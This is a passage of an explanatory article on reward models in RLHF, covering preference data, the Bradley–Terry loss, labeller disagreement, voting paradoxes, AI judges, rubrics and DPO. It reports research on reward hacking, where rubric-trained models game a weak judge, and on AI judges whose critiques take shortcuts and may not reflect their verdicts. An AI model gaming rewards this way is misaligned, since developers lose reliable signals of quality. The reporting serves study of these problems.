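# Reward models in RLHF: what they learn, why they are hard to build openly, and who can use the best ones

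## What a reward model does in the training of a chatbot

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, meant to measure how good the answer is. Developers train it on people's choices between answers. They then use its score as the reward when they train a chatbot by reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system tries things out and shifts toward whatever earned a higher reward. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The reward model is used during training, so users of the chatbot see only its effects.

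### Why the reward has to be learned

A program that learns chess can get its reward from the rules of the game, because every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Nobody has a similar rule for scoring answers to "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", an example prompt from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on ChatGPT's forerunner InstructGPT. A programmer could write code to count the ideas and check the spelling, but it is harder to write code that judges whether the ideas would help anybody. People who can spot bad advice at a glance mostly can't write down how they did it. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), human feedback has its biggest advantage where intuitions are easy to elicit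 but hard to formalise.

People have tried scoring text with formulas. The standard formula for summaries was ROUGE, which counts the overlap in wording between a summary and a human-written reference. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) found that a reward model predicted human preferences between summaries better than ROUGE did, and that training against the reward model also produced summaries people liked better. The paper also points out that plain imitation of human writing has a weakness, because the training objective does not distinguish an invented fact from an unusual synonym.

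The basic reason to use a reward model is that the training signal has to come from people, who are too slow to judge everything a system does in training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can require thousands of hours of experience, far more than people could label. They collected human judgments on less than 1% of their system's interactions with its environment and used a learned model to supply the reward for the rest.

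People could write good answers for the system to learn from, but then it would learn only from what they can produce. The research programme in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) rests on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. The paper notes that judging a bare yes or no can take as much knowledge as answering the question, but that evaluating is easier again when the user also wants an explanation.

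People can also grade answers one at a time, but Christiano and colleagues found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. They also ran tests in which a program that knew the true reward supplied the comparisons or scores instead of people. Learning from comparisons worked much better on simulated robots, but neither method was consistently better on Atari games. The case for comparisons therefore depends somewhat more on how people judge than on any general advantage for the learning algorithm.

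### One prompt through the pipeline

The career prompt can serve to show the stages, with the figures from InstructGPT.

Training a chatbot starts with a base model, which is a language model trained to predict the next piece of text, mostly on documents from the internet. It might respond to the prompt with five ideas, or it might add another request of the same sort, since the internet also contains lists of requests. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that follows a question about the capital of France with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

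Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fixes this. Labellers write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developers train the base model to imitate them. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some from the labellers. After SFT, the model reliably answers the career prompt. But the SFT data contains only one example answer per prompt, with no information about which of two passable answers is better or what a bad one looks like.

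The next step is to collect preference pairs. The fine-tuned model generates several answers to a prompt, and a labeller judges which is better. OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine answers for each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking several at a time is efficient because a ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. Lambert stresses that the preferred answer in a pair is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

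The developers then build the reward model from a language model, usually the fine-tuned one. They replace the last layer, which chooses the next piece of text, with one that outputs a single number. Training pushes the score of the preferred answer above the score of the rejected one, using the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one answer is preferred. OpenAI's reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the chatbot had 175 billion. This saved a lot of computing, and training at the larger size could be unstable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the score as a learned signal of preference, not necessarily a calibrated probability that the answer is correct. A score of 2.3 means little on its own, but it ranks an answer above another answer to the same prompt that scores 1.1.

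The last stage is reinforcement learning. The chatbot being trained is now called the policy, meaning the probability distribution over answers that it assigns to any prompt. The policy generates an answer to the career prompt, the reward model scores the whole answer, and an algorithm (proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, in the early work) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. OpenAI used 31,000 further prompts for this stage, with the reward model's scores taking the place of human labels.

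Developers usually subtract a charge for straying too far from the starting point. In the form that Stiennon and colleagues used, the reward for answer y to prompt x is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

where r is the reward model's score, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the answer, π₀(y | x) is the probability that the fine-tuned model gave to it before reinforcement learning began, and β sets the size of the charge. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence. It is zero if nothing has changed. At 5 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) the policy typically finds its own answers about 150 times as probable as the starting model did. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the charge. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps the answers close to the kind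 that the reward model saw in its own training. Outside that range the score can go on rising while the answers get worse, which is known as over-optimisation.

A reward model can also be used in a much simpler way, called best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. Bai and colleagues did this with a model they presented to their labellers, usually with n = 16. Generating each reply this way takes n times as much computation.

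Developers can repeat the last three stages. As the policy changes, it produces answers unlike those in the old preference pairs, and new comparisons keep the reward model up to date. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the beginning of training, their system sometimes learned to play Pong without losing points or scoring any, which led to very long volleys.

### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

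Learning a reward from human judgments is older than chatbots. Lambert traces the approach to TAMER, a system in which people scored an agent's actions one by one and a model learned to predict the scores. Most later work refers back to a paper by Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, in which people watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 such choices, which took people less than an hour to make. The backflip is a good demonstration because anyone can recognise one, but hardly anyone could write a reward function for it or steer the robot through it by hand.

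A year later, Leike and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, turned the technique into a research direction. They proposed that the reward model learn what to achieve and the policy learn how to achieve it. They hoped this would scale to tasks too complex for a person to evaluate directly, with already trained systems helping the person judge. They said success was not guaranteed, and they set aside the question of whose preferences the reward should follow.

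OpenAI researchers applied the method to language models in 2019, and the first convincing result came from Stiennon and colleagues, who collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only by imitation. For the 6.7-billion-parameter models, longer summaries explained about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training.

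InstructGPT extended this from summaries to whatever customers typed in. Ouyang and colleagues reported that labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. A separate group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This is some evidence that the model had not just learned the tastes of the 40 or so contractors who trained it, though both groups came from the same vendors.

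In Anthropic's assistant paper, published a month later, Bai and colleagues left out supervised fine-tuning on written answers. They collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and in the last phase they retrained the reward model and the policy about once a week on fresh data. When ChatGPT came out at the end of that year, OpenAI said it had trained the model with InstructGPT's method, with slight differences in data collection.

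### Learned and verifiable rewards in 2026

Some tasks can be scored without guessing what a person would prefer. A program can compare the answer to a math problem with the known solution, or run unit tests on code. These rewards are called verifiable, and Lambert now sees most of the innovation in reinforcement learning that uses them. The name comes from Tülu 3, an open training recipe that the Allen Institute for AI released in late 2024. The method became famous with DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

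Both recipes still used preferences. Tülu 3 trained directly on around a million preference pairs, without a separate reward model, and then on only about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek trained R1 at length on problems with checkable answers. It then ended with a mixed stage that gives a fair picture of how the work is divided, with verifiable rewards for reasoning problems and reward models for general requests.

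How much of the scoring needs a learned reward model, rather than a program, depends on what people use a chatbot for. In the data that Ouyang and colleagues collected, open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of customers' prompts, while classification and question answering made up about 18%. Those figures describe customers in 2022, and the share of coding work has surely grown since. A single request can also need both kinds of scoring. A program can check that every sentence of a poem about a goldfish begins with the letter g, but not that the poem is any good. Similarly, code can pass its unit tests and still come with a baffling explanation.

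Tone, general helpfulness and, perhaps less obviously, refusals also need a learned reward model for the same reason. It is easy to detect that a chatbot refused, but whether it should have refused depends on the request. Some refusals are also better than others. Bai and colleagues wanted their model to explain why a request was harmful and maybe talk the person out of it, but a flat "I can't answer that" would also pass any simple test.

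Reward models also have uses outside reinforcement learning. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports that they are currently used for rejection sampling, which means generating many answers and keeping the high-scoring ones for further fine-tuning. Scoring methods have also become less settled. An AI judge, a language model that assesses answers in words before giving a verdict, can replace the single-number scorer. Several 2026 recipes train separate specialist models, each with its own reinforcement learning, then merge their skills into one chatbot. The leading companies don't publish full details of their training, so outsiders can't tell what share of the reward used to train their newest models is learned.

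### "Preference model" or "reward model"

Reward models are also called preference models. *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) treats the two terms as synonyms. It traces "reward model" to OpenAI's papers on summarisation and "preference model" to earlier work at Anthropic, whose assistant paper uses "preference model" throughout.

"Preference model" is a reasonable name, because the model is trained on people's choices between answers and its scores are fitted to predict those choices. Bai and colleagues found that, for a model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, the difference between two answers' scores predicted very well how often their crowdworkers chose one over the other.

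One objection to the name "reward model" is that it implies too much. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, chose the term deliberately, because the model serves as an optimisation target and does not accurately represent human values. They point out that reinforcement learning took the idea of reward from the study of animal behaviour and from control engineering, where the same action in the same state always earns the same reward. Human preferences, however, change over time and depend on the setting in which people are asked about them.

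The early papers support the objection. To build their harmlessness data, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers provoke the model and pick the more harmful of two answers, so a reward model for harmlessness has to give the picked answer the lower score. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers prioritise helpfulness to the user in training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". The training reward therefore reflected priorities the developers had chosen, which by their own account were not the ones they cared about most. Some labels involve no human choice between answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, lists AI feedback and automatic task verifiers among the possible sources.

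Even when the labels are sincere human choices, they come from particular people who disagree. Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers preferred the same answer only about 63% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that training aligned InstructGPT to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and not to any broader notion of human values. One advantage of the term "reward model" is that it doesn't specify whose idea of a good answer the score reflects.

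## How human comparisons are turned into a score

A language model reads text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it produces a long list of numbers that encodes what it has read so far. Its output layer normally turns the list at the last position into probabilities for the next token. A reward model replaces that layer with one that multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds the results to get the score. Developers use the last position because the model has read the whole prompt and answer only at that point. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) reports that the list has 4,096 entries in a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, so the new layer is tiny. Training adjusts the new layer's weights and usually the rest of the network.

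Nobody gives the network a correct score for any answer. It has only the labellers' choices to learn from.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, connects the scores to the choices. It gives every answer a positive strength. The probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is the strength of answer 1 divided by the two strengths together. If the strength is e^r, where r is the score, this becomes

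P(1 preferred to 2) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model gives two answers scores of 2.0 and 1.0. Their strengths, calculated by raising e to each score, are 7.39 and 2.72, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the first answer is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. A gap of 2 would give 88%, and equal scores would give 50%.

Training tries to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. For one comparison, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

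loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 if the labeller prefers the first answer and −log 0.27 = 1.31 if they prefer the second.

The slope of the loss raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's score by equal amounts. These amounts are proportional to the probability that the model had assigned to the opposite choice, which in the example is 0.27 if the labeller agrees with the model and 0.73 if not. If an update changed the scores directly, with a step size of 0.1, agreement would move them to 2.027 and 0.973, and disagreement to 1.927 and 1.073. A surprising label therefore has almost three times the effect of an expected one. Real training changes the network's weights instead, so each comparison also shifts the scores of answers that nobody compared, which is what allows a reward model to score new answers.

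Suppose 100 people compare the two answers and 73 prefer the first. Their choices widen the gap with a total force of 73 × 0.27, and the other 27 people's choices narrow it with a total force of 27 × 0.73. The two forces are equal, so the gap stays at 1. Training settles when the predicted probability matches the share of people who choose the answer. If everyone chooses the same answer, no gap is wide enough to make the predicted probability 100%, so the scores would keep moving apart for as long as training continued. Lambert notes that developers usually go through the data only once, because a reward model easily overfits (memorises its examples without learning anything that carries over to new ones).

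When people rank nine answers to a prompt, each answer appears in eight of the resulting pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI shuffled such pairs together as if they were independent examples, the reward model overfit after a single pass through the data. They fixed this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update.

The loss also ignores how strongly a labeller prefers an answer. Many labelling forms have grades such as "slightly better" and "much better", but Lambert reports that developers usually reduce these to a plain win or loss. For Llama 2, Meta tried to use the grades by subtracting a margin from the score gap inside the loss, so that a clear win needed a larger gap than a narrow one. It dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

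### What the loss leaves undetermined

Adding the same constant to every score changes neither the prediction nor the loss. If the scores in the example were 102 and 101, the gap would still be 1. Since labellers compare answers to the same prompt, the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. A reward model could score every answer about careers near 50 and every poem about a goldfish near −3, placing an excellent poem far below terrible career advice, without any increase in its loss.

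Ouyang and colleagues partly addressed this before reinforcement learning by shifting all scores so that answers written by labellers averaged zero. This sets one overall zero point but doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. The offsets between prompts probably aren't arbitrary in practice, since the same weights score every prompt, but the comparisons provide no check on them. Discarding all answers below a fixed score, or averaging scores over different prompts, therefore relies on offsets that the training data did not determine. Choosing the best of several answers to one prompt is safe, because the offset shifts all their scores equally.

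The gap between two scores means more than either score alone, but its size depends on the labellers. Suppose 90% of people prefer one answer to another. The fitted gap is log 9, or about 2.2. If coin flips replace half of the labels, the share falls to 70% and the gap to about 0.85. The answers and their order haven't changed, so a reward model can still learn the right order from labels with a lot of random error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 84.3% with clean training labels on RewardBench, a widely used set of test comparisons. Accuracy was 75.7% with half of the training labels random, and 53.2%, about what guessing would give, with all of them random.

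### How noisy the labels are

Real labels are noisy too. The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for labellers in the training groups. Accuracy near 70% is common for this sort of data. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) reports 72.6% for a standard reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons.

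Whether 70% accuracy is good for InstructGPT's reward model depends on how the labellers' disagreement is spread across pairs. If every pair were equally contested, 73% agreement would imply a split of about 84 to 16 on each, and a model that always predicted the majority choice would be right 84% of the time. If labellers were instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, no model could be expected to be right more than 73% of the time. The averages don't show whether the reward model was close to the best possible or well short of it.

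Newer figures for agreement vary with the dataset and the way of counting. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement among human annotators on a sample of 300 prompts, compared with 60–75% in earlier work. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverging Preferences* that annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the pairs of answers in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in Nvidia's HelpSteer2. That count leaves out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. It is also stricter than comparing two annotators at a time and averaging the results, because a single dissenter among four annotators is enough to count as disagreement.

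Some published agreement figures are high because the developers removed the disagreement. Nvidia measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, weighted so that large disagreements count more. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that kappa for its helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after extra rounds of review. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which covers a later set of direct comparisons, describes keeping the three most similar annotations for each task and dropping tasks where even those were far apart. Kappa was then 0.843, or 0.878 without ties. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report 0.89 on about 40,000 comparisons after similar filtering. They also credit stricter recruitment, which may well have helped, but a high kappa among annotations that were kept because they agree is weak evidence that people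 agree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found a kappa of 0.389 on HelpSteer2 with the contested pairs left in.

Most of the dissenting annotators had not made mistakes, which weakens the case for filtering. Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined samples of contested pairs and found that taste or an underspecified prompt influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. The most common cause was length. In one example, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the annotators had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Factual errors and other failures played a part in 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. These percentages are rough because the samples were small and the researchers agreed only moderately with each other about the causes.

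Random errors tend to cancel out as the dataset grows, but differences in taste between labellers remain, so the score gets closer to the combined preferences of the group that did the labelling.

### Three consistent people and no consistent score

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that everyone's choices reflect the same set of scores and differ only by chance. A predicted 73% preference for the first answer could mean that each person would pick it 73% of the time, or that 73% of people would always pick it and the rest never would. The scores are the same in both cases. Similarly, a score gap of zero could mean that nobody has a preference, or that two equal groups strongly prefer opposite answers.

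Reward models often strongly favour one answer even when people are split. Developers commonly replace several annotators' labels with the majority vote, which makes a 3–1 split look unanimous. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested a strong open reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. On pairs where annotators agreed, it gave its favoured answer an average 84% chance of winning. On pairs that most annotators had called a tie, the average was still 76%. When the researchers trained their own models on every individual label, the models became less confident but still treated contested pairs much like agreed ones.

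Sometimes no set of scores can fit the majority's choices. Suppose three people rank three answers:

- Ann prefers A to B and B to C.
- Ben prefers B to C and C to A.
- Cara prefers C to A and A to B.

Three people can each have consistent preferences among responses A, B and C and still be split so that two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This pattern is called a Condorcet cycle. No score can match all three majorities, because it would have to put A above B, B above C and C above A.

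Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, work through the same majorities in terms of score gaps. A two-thirds majority calls for a gap of log 2, or 0.69, so the three gaps around the cycle should add up to 2.08. For any scores whatever, they add up to zero:

(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0

The best fit gives all three answers the same score, so for every pair it predicts a 50% chance that either answer is preferred. More comparisons from the same people would not improve the fit.

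A more capable network doesn't necessarily help either. A crude network that can't distinguish A from C gives them the same score and mispredicts choices between them. A better network can tell them apart, but its scores still can't fit the cycle. Dong and colleagues prove that the avoidable loss is the sum of these two kinds of error. Under mild assumptions, a richer representation reduces the lower bound on the error from failing to distinguish answers and raises the bound on the error from cycles. In their experiments on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

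It is less clear how often cycles matter for chatbots. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that some score can reproduce all the majority choices if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. They also prove that, with at least three labellers, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of possible answers grows. But this second result requires only one cycle anywhere among all the answers, and its proof assumes that every possible ranking has some chance of occurring, including those that put gibberish first. It is weak evidence about cycles among the few good answers that a developer has to choose between. Most public datasets can't show how common those cycles are, because they have only one annotator per prompt.

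### Which preferences the score follows

Even without a cycle, fitting one score to people who disagree amounts to holding a vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted score ranks answers in the same order as a Borda count, which here means the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. Their result applies when choices depend on "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a person's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the person is or which instructions they were following. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the answers, and a model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

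*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that a Borda count can fail to select the answer that a majority prefers to each of the others. Suppose three people rank the answers A, B, C and two people rank them B, C, A. The table shows how many of the five prefer the answer in each row to the one in each column.

| Answer | Over A | Over B | Over C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
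| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although most people prefer A to B. If the developers had never generated C, A would have scored highest. So the order of two answers can depend on which other answers were compared.

The same example shows how labellers could benefit from lying. Suppose the two people who like B best actually consider A second best. If they said so, A's average would rise to 80% and A would beat B. By claiming to like A least, they keep B ahead. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that labellers could manipulate RLHF in this way, though a labeller would need some idea of how others were voting to do it well.

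Comparisons also don't record how much people care. In an example from the same paper, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the information is worth −1 to 80% of students and +10 to the other 20%. Its average value is +1.2, so the assistant should include it. But 80% of the choices go against it, and the answer without it scores about 1.4 higher. The paper proves that no method can always recover average values from comparisons alone. It also notes that giving strong feelings less weight may be good when the people with the most extreme preferences want something dangerous.

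### Using more than one number

The main reply to these problems is to stop reducing each answer to a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues built a reward model that outputs a distribution of possible scores for each answer, with a wide spread where people's choices conflict. They tested it on Anthropic's data, in which some labels reward helpfulness and others harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving). Using the average of the distribution raised the rate to as much as 32.1%. Using the low end reduced it to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The improvement therefore came from scoring contested answers cautiously, which developers have to choose to do.

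Developers can also score several qualities separately, such as helpfulness and safety. This makes the trade-offs visible, but *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that multi-dimensional systems such as ArmoRM still can't represent a cycle. Once a developer combines the qualities into a total, the answers are back on a single scale. Other models predict the outcome of a comparison directly. In its simplest form, one such method, GPM, gives each answer two coordinates and compares answers a and b by computing a₁b₂ − a₂b₁. If A, B and C are equally spaced around a circle, each beats the next, as in rock, paper, scissors.

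Such a model doesn't measure how good a single answer is. Nash learning, which Google DeepMind introduced, avoids the need for individual scores by training two chatbots against each other, each to give answers that people would prefer to the other's. For Ann, Ben and Cara, the solution is to give A, B and C a third of the time each. Liu, Long and colleagues show that the method mixes answers like this exactly when no answer beats all the others by majority, so it can preserve some minority preferences. When one answer does beat all the others, the method still settles on that one.

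Personalised reward models let the score depend on the user. They need data that shows how people's preferences differ, and the usual way of collecting comparisons is bad at providing it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide differences in the answers they preferred, even within a country. The 21 language models they tested gave much more uniform answers. For instance, some people asking for help with a loss would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the candidate answers are secular, the labels can't show who wanted which kind. Asking one model for four answers with diverse values worked better than sampling from all 21 models. The researchers used this approach to collect 233,319 comparisons, with at least ten annotators on more than 2,500 of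 the prompts.

Personalisation has had modest results so far. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of answers of similar general quality, only one of which meets a particular user's stated needs. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached at most 75.94% accuracy in any of three subject areas, though it had also written the test answers. Reward models designed for personalisation did no better than general ones. One of them, VPL, scored between 58% and 67%, while a general Skywork model of the same size scored between 67% and 72% without seeing anything about the user. The test had only one question per user, which handicaps methods meant to learn a person's tastes from several.

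## AI judges, rubrics and implicit rewards as alternatives to a trained scorer

A standard reward model gives no reasons for its scores. If one set of career advice gets 2.3 and another gets 1.1, developers can only guess why. Many now use an AI judge, which writes out its reasons and often follows a checklist. Others train the chatbot directly on preference pairs, with no separate scorer. Each of these methods still produces some kind of reward, and most still depend on human choices at some stage.

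### AI judges

An AI judge receives a prompt, one or more answers and usually instructions about what to look for. It writes an assessment, and a program extracts the verdict, which is either a score for each answer or a choice between two. Any capable chatbot can do this if prompted, but developers often train a model specifically for judging.

An early version was Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. A language model read two answers and chose the one that better followed a written principle, such as being less harmful. Anthropic then trained an ordinary preference model on those choices, so the method still used a trained scorer. The AI replaced the crowdworkers who had labelled harmlessness, but people still compared answers for helpfulness. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, which it uses to train its Claude models. According to the announcement,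 *Claude's new constitution*, the document mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, while the old one listed standalone principles. The change presumably leaves more to the judgment of any model that applies it.

Giving a judge principles doesn't always make it more accurate. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write its own principles before judging a set of difficult chat comparisons, and its accuracy went from 76.1% to 75.9%. When the researchers kept only principles that had led to correct verdicts, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 77.8%, and that of a weaker model, Gemma-2-27B, rose from 59.1% to 68.0%. Some of these gains come from using the correct verdicts to choose the principles.

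The same researchers, at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, then trained a judge, DeepSeek-GRM, to write better principles. For each prompt, it writes principles, then a critique, then a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for each answer. During reinforcement learning, the judge received a reward of +1 if it gave the best answer the highest score and −1 otherwise. Existing preference data determined which answer was best, so the judge learned from the same kind of labels as a standard reward model.

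DeepSeek-GRM can also assess the same answers several times, with different principles each time, and add up the scores. With 32 assessments the total runs from 32 to 320, which makes ties much rarer. Accuracy improved with more assessments, and improved further when an ordinary scalar reward model, trained to recognise sound assessments, selected the more reliable half.

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge to pick the better of two answers. The judge first classifies the prompt. For a maths or coding problem, it works out its own solution and compares the answers with that. For general chat, it writes a weighted list of criteria and explains why it chose them. The researchers first trained it to imitate about 8,700 assessments from stronger models, then used reinforcement learning, again with +1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. Their best model beat much larger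 scalar models on average over three benchmarks, though not on every one.

This training rewards only the verdict, not the reasons for it. A judge that chooses between two answers at random is right half the time, and a lucky guess after a nonsensical critique earns the same +1 as a sound assessment. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) criticises existing methods for expecting good reasoning to follow from correct outcomes. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues told their judge in advance which answer was best, it sometimes took shortcuts in the critique, especially on reasoning tasks. Being able to read a judge's critique helps developers, but the critique may not be what produced the verdict.

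### Rubrics

A rubric is a checklist for one prompt. An AI judge decides whether the answer meets each item, and the reward is the total weight of the items met divided by the total weight of all items. The table shows an invented rubric for the career prompt, using the weights that *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave to four grades of item.

| Item | Grade | Weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
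|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives five different ideas | Essential | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Makes each idea specific enough to act on | Important | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Mentions burnout as a possible cause | Optional | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids telling the user to resign at once | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| **Reward** | | | 2.2 / 2.9 = 0.76 | 2.0 / 2.9 = 0.69 |

The vaguer answer scores higher because the more specific one tells a tired person to quit their job. A developer who disagrees can see which weight to change, which is an advantage over a scalar reward model. A rubric with a single item that a program can check is a verifiable reward, so rubrics extend that method to prompts with no known answer.

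Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4o used a reference answer to write a rubric of 7 to 20 items, and GPT-4o-mini graded 16 of the model's answers. They tested the model on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on plain 1-to-10 ratings. A similar model trained on science prompts gained up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The best method showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall rating, instead of adding up item scores with fixed weights. This worked better but made the reward harder to inspect.

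Part of the improvement came from the reference answers. In a smaller experiment with 3,500 training prompts, plain ratings led to a HealthBench score of 23.9%. Showing the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and giving it a rubric written without a reference answer raised it to 32.0%. A rubric written from a reference answer raised it to 35.9%, about the same as the 34.8% reached with human-written rubrics.

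GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the final HealthBench answers, so some of the HealthBench gain could come from answers that happen to suit that judge. The multiple-choice result doesn't have this problem.

Later work at Scale AI suggests that the concern is justified. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a closely related model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and again with GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate and costs more to run. Three stronger models then regraded the answers. With GPT-4o-mini on medical prompts, all three rejected a growing share of the items that the training judge had newly begun to mark as met, rising from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was to pass an answer that had only one of two things an item required.

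A stronger judge can't make up for something the rubric leaves out. After a model was trained on medical prompts with the stronger judge, the three regrading models chose its answers over the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but chose the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's scores rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

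About 90% of the weight in these rubrics was for things an answer should include. This is natural, since those are much easier to list than all the ways an answer could go wrong. The career rubric above has the same gap, and would give full marks to five sensible ideas buried in 2,000 words of padding.

These results rely on AI models as the reference. The regrading models agreed with human experts on individual items about as well as experts agree with each other, but that check didn't cover the models' overall preferences. Limited computing power also restricted Mahmoud and colleagues to one training run per setting, and they present the link between the rubrics' gap and the decline in quality as a correlation.

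Developers can combine rubrics with automated checks. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a model to predict how software environments respond to an agent, gives a rubric score nine times the weight of a pass-or-fail check. It reports that the check reduces gaming of the rubric score. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone.

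### DPO and its implicit reward

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which researchers at Stanford introduced in 2023, trains a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate scorer or reinforcement learning. It relies on algebra that turns the policy itself into a reward model.

The starting point is the usual RLHF objective, a high average score with a charge β for moving away from the starting policy π₀. For one prompt x, the objective can be rewritten as

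average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ] = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

where π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

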